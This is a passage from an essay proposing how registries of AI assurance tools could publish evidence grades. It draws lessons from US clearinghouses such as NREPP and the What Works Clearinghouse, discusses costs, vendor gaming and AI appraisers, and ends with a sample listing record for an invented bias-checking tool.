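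In 2019 the Trust was free to use but had much less content than the Clearinghouse, since ECRI had to rebuild the collection almost from scratch. The appraisal method survived because the NEATS assessments were public and the contractor knew how to use them. An AI registry should publish its criteria and completed appraisals in a form that another organisation could take over.

### Mental-health and substance-use programmes

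The National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices (NREPP) shows how a grading scheme can deteriorate. SAMHSA, the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, started it in 1997 as a ranking of programmes that experts recommended, and relaunched it in 2007 with stricter rules. *Suspension of the National Registry of Evidence-Based Programs and Practices* (Green-Hennessy, 2018) describes the 2007 version as a tool for helping users decide. It included numerical ratings of research quality and readiness for wider use, as well as notes on adverse effects, and studies had to meet minimum standards. By June 2015 it covered 388 programmes, and it had about 30,000 visitors a month, according to *Intermediary/purveyor organizations for evidence-based interventions in the US child mental health*.

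In 2015 SAMHSA replaced the numbers with traffic-light colours: green for effective, yellow for promising and red for ineffective. It was unclear how reviewers arrived at a colour. SAMHSA added a standard measure of effect size, which made results easier to combine, but dropped the minimum standards for studies and the information on adverse effects and replications. It also cut the number of expert reviewers from four to two for new programmes and to one for repeat reviews.

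Green-Hennessy compared the quality assessments of 110 programmes that were reviewed under both sets of rules. The older assessments used an average of 3.0 references and the newer ones 2.0. For about 6% of outcomes in the newer reviews, SAMHSA warned readers not to rely on the effect size because the studies were too weak. It still rated the programme "promising" in 78% of those cases.

SAMHSA also introduced an "inconclusive" rating and said it would discourage people from treating a listing as an endorsement. A year after receiving that rating, several programmes were advertising themselves as "listed on NREPP". RAND's *Evidence-Based Treatments May Be Casualties of War on Drugs* (2018) likewise called the registry "a kind of 'Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval'", after an American consumer label. A grade on the registry's website doesn't help customers who see only the vendor's website.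 An AI registry could list only tools whose vendors agree to quote the grade in any advertisement that mentions the listing.

SAMHSA ended the contract for NREPP and stopped updating the database, The Hill reported in *Trump administration ends registry for substance abuse, mental health programs*. The agency's head, Elinore McCance-Katz, said in January 2018 that the registry had poor standards and had virtually ignored serious mental illness. Green-Hennessy replied that 356 of the 479 programmes had a review under the stricter 2007 rules, and that 35 were specifically for people with serious mental illness. SAMHSA's replacement website relied heavily on expert consensus. Eleven of its 44 mental-health resources were SAMHSA's own pages, where the agency called treatments evidence-based without citing any references.

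Green-Hennessy was not a neutral observer, because Green-Hennessy had published a review of NREPP with its developer, K. D. Hennessy. The article concludes that NREPP went wrong when it lost its developer. The counts were easy to check while the database was online, but it was permanently inaccessible by the time Mayo-Wilson, Grant and Supplee began collecting data on similar registries for *Clearinghouse Standards of Evidence on the Transparency, Openness, and Reproducibility* (2021).

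The weak reviews made it easier to discredit the strong ones. A registry that changes its rules should therefore show which rules it used for each grade, and should leave a tool ungraded if it can't afford a proper review.

### Education programmes

The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, which contractors run for the department, uses separate criteria for individual studies and for the effectiveness of a programme. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found that it also publishes results for each outcome in a standard table and reports whether a programme's developer was involved in a study. Outsiders can use such an archive to look for patterns across many reviews, as Wolf and colleagues did when they compared developers' studies with independent ones.

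The What Works Clearinghouse was one of ten US federally funded clearinghouses that Mayo-Wilson and colleagues compared. It was still active in October 2020, while three of the others had stopped reviewing new studies. Only three of the ten considered investigators' conflicts of interest. Two, not including the What Works Clearinghouse, considered whether researchers had registered a study. A clearinghouse that ignores registration has little protection against publication bias. None of the ten considered whether researchers had shared their data or code.

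The same grade can also mean different things when different organisations award it. In *How to Be an Informed Consumer of Evidence Ratings*, Bergum, Grigg and colleagues (2019), who run a clearinghouse, counted 21 clearinghouses that rate effectiveness. Some required a more thorough literature search and stronger results than others for their top rating. If the OECD and the UK each invented a scale, a tool in both registries could be "promising" in one and "unproven" in the other on identical evidence. They should agree on a scale before either starts grading.

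### New tools, legal claims and gaming

A new tool has no track record, so grading could favour old tools from large companies that can pay for studies. This is a strong objection to a high threshold for listing, but a weaker one to grades if they clearly separate "not yet tested" from "tested, with poor results". Bergum and colleagues argue that where no strategy with strong evidence fits local priorities, an untested one can be the better choice, especially if someone evaluates it. A registry could help by introducing makers of new tools to organisations willing to try them and publish the results.

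Registries may also fear legal claims. A maker could sue over a poor grade that cost it sales, and a buyer could sue after relying on a good one. The OECD already states that it cannot be held responsible for problems resulting from the links it posts. Such a disclaimer is easier to defend when the registry makes no judgements of its own. A registry would need legal advice before it started publishing grades, because its protection would then depend on the country and on whether it is a public body.

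Still, the 21 clearinghouses in the American inventory show that organisations can publish effectiveness ratings despite this risk. Careful wording would reduce the risk. The registry can document a factual statement such as "flagged 10 of 100 sound models in a test of version 3.2", while calling a tool "unreliable" invites a dispute. The registry should also let makers see a draft and correct factual errors. Kaye and Dixon point out that credit-scoring laws have long included error correction and a formal dispute process, and a registry could borrow both.

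The fear that makers will build tools to score well is realistic. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues report that researchers often design studies to meet federal clearinghouses' standards, partly because the ratings can affect billions of dollars of public funding. This helps when the standards reward good research. If a registry rewarded any test on known faults, makers might choose faults their tools easily find.

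Keeping the test models secret would help, but a maker could still submit many versions of a tool and advertise the best result, which would overstate the tool's accuracy. A registry should limit the number of attempts and publish all the results.

### What the World Privacy Forum asked for

In their 2023 report for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon proposed that tools come with documentation listing the developer, the release date, the results of any validation, and the contexts in which people should and should not use the tool. They also wanted it to include the cost of using the tool and validating its results, how users could complain, and who financed, provided and published the tool.

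They urged the OECD to bring together international stakeholders and write a best-practice framework for organisations that publish catalogues of tools. They treated these organisations as gatekeepers with some responsibility for quality, a role the OECD largely rejects in its disclaimer. The framework would build on the one the OECD already uses to describe tools.

The World Privacy Forum made a related request in response to a December 2023 call for public comments from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It asked NIST to test available tools, find out how existing quality standards apply to them, and develop common practices for labelling and documentation.

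The OECD has not visibly adopted these proposals. In July 2026 its FAQ still described no appraisal of evidence, although use cases partly meet the request for a feedback channel. The work was originally a response to NIST's invitation for comments to help it carry out an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The proposals would be an improvement, but a registry's form should also have fields for the numbers from each test and for the funder's role as well as its name.

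### Who would appraise, and at what cost

Registry staff know the registry's rules but may not be able to judge whether a test dataset is suitable. Academics can, though some will have built competing tools. Toolmakers may be the quickest to notice a trick but have the most obvious conflicts of interest. A mixed panel of four seems the best compromise, with nobody appraising a tool they have a stake in. Green-Hennessy cites a survey in which national registries typically used between two and 13 reviewers.

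Appraisal could be slow, judging by NREPP's growth. If NREPP had 25 programmes at its launch in March 2007 and 388 in June 2015, it added about 44 a year. At that rate, appraising the 938 tools listed in the OECD Catalogue in July 2025 would take about 21 years.

For a rough budget, suppose each of four appraisers spends three hours on a tool, and a staff member spends eight hours finding studies, checking facts and corresponding with the maker. At £60 an hour, those 20 hours would cost £1,200 per tool, or about £1.1 million for all 938. The first 100 would cost £120,000. These figures leave out management, legal advice and any new testing, which could easily cost more than the appraisals.

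A registry should start with the tools that public bodies use for decisions about people, because mistakes there probably do the most harm. It shouldn't let makers choose the order. Because its funding was irregular, NREPP had to rely on developers' nominations in its early years, and it ended up with a disproportionate number of commercial prevention programmes. Makers also shouldn't pay for appraisals of their own tools, since the registry would then depend on the companies it was grading. Public funding avoids that conflict but can end abruptly, as it did for two of the registries above.

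### AI appraisers

An AI model could read a tool's documentation in seconds, so a registry short of money might ask one to do the grading. The closest test of this idea is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), which gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts and 50% for guessing.

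The best model scored 60% on 92 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, so it was barely distinguishable from guessing. No other model did clearly better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41%.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. An AI appraiser used by a registry might similarly reward a maker for filling in every box neatly, regardless of the quality of the test described.

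Human experts did not do especially well either. Ten researchers rated the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs. They agreed with colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Among the later judgements, agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence. The 77% covers only the clear cases, in which a confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A registry should therefore ask appraisers how confident they are and publish the answer.

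A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong reasonably objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model couldn't search the web. Predicting which proposal researchers will like is also different from checking a finished study against written criteria, and checking may well be easier. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark closer to checking, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals that carry conference reviewers' scores for soundness.

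AI does much better where success is measurable. In Anthropic's experiments on ten well-defined alignment failures in AI models, AI agents developed better remedies than 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. This suggests that registries could use AI agents to run tests rather than to judge them. An agent could install a tool, run it on files with known answers and report the errors. A person could then check the report.

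AI could also find outside studies and flag missing answers. Someone would need to check samples of this work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

If a registry also used AI to assign the grades, makers could write documentation to get better grades from the model, and a model from OpenAI or Anthropic might have to grade its own developer's tools. Before relying on AI grades, a registry could have a human panel and a model independently appraise the same listings, including some with planted flaws, such as a tool tuned on its own test data. If the model missed flaws that the panel caught, it would not be ready to grade listings.

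### A model listing record

The record below is for an invented tool that checks CV-screening models.

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Detects bias against women in models that screen English-language CVs | Maker |
| Version | Tested: 3.2. Current: 3.4, which has a different alarm threshold | Maker |
| Evidence grade | Low certainty for version 3.2, which flagged 80 of 100 models with a planted bias and 10 of 100 without one. No studies of its effect on hiring | Appraisers |
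| Failure conditions | Often raises false alarms with fewer than 50 applicants per group. Does not check combinations of sex and race | Maker, then appraisers |
| Interests | Company A sells the tool and a CV-screening model. It paid University B to run the test and could not block publication | Maker and testers |
| Appraisers | Two academics, one auditor and one toolmaker, all named, with no stake in the tool. Confidence: medium | Registry |
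| Review date | Appraised December 2026. Next review due now, because the threshold has changed | Registry |
| Right of reply | Company A: "The new threshold halves false alarms." Registry: "We have not seen a test of this" | Maker and registry |

The grade starts at high and loses one level because planted biases may differ from accidental ones. It loses another for imprecision, since the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%. The record should include these reasons, perhaps behind a link, so that the maker knows what kind of study would raise the grade.

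A registry could immediately add the claim, version, failure conditions, interests and right of reply to its form, because makers can supply them. At first, it could use the date the maker last confirmed the entry as the review date. The OECD could collect the answers for existing listings in its twice-yearly update. It already retrieves data from GitHub automatically, so it could also retrieve the latest version number and flag any listing whose test results are for an older version. The UK Portfolio could split its limitations heading into practical difficulties and failure conditions.

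A registry can add the evidence grade and the appraisers' names only after an appraisal. Until then, the grade field should read "Not appraised" so that nobody mistakes a blank field for a pass.
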